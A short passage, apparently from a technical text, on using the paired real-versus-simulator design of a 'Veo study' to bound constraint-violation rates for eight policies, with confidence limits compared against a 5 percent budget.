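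The paired design of the Veo study could be used to estimate D for its eight policies if the judges also recorded violations. If a policy never violated the constraint in 80 real runs, its violation rate would be below 3.7 percent with 95 percent confidence. For all eight policies at once, that limit would rise to 6.1 percent, which is too weak for a budget of 5 percent. The estimate would also cover only those eight policies, so any policy later optimized inside the simulator would need a new one.
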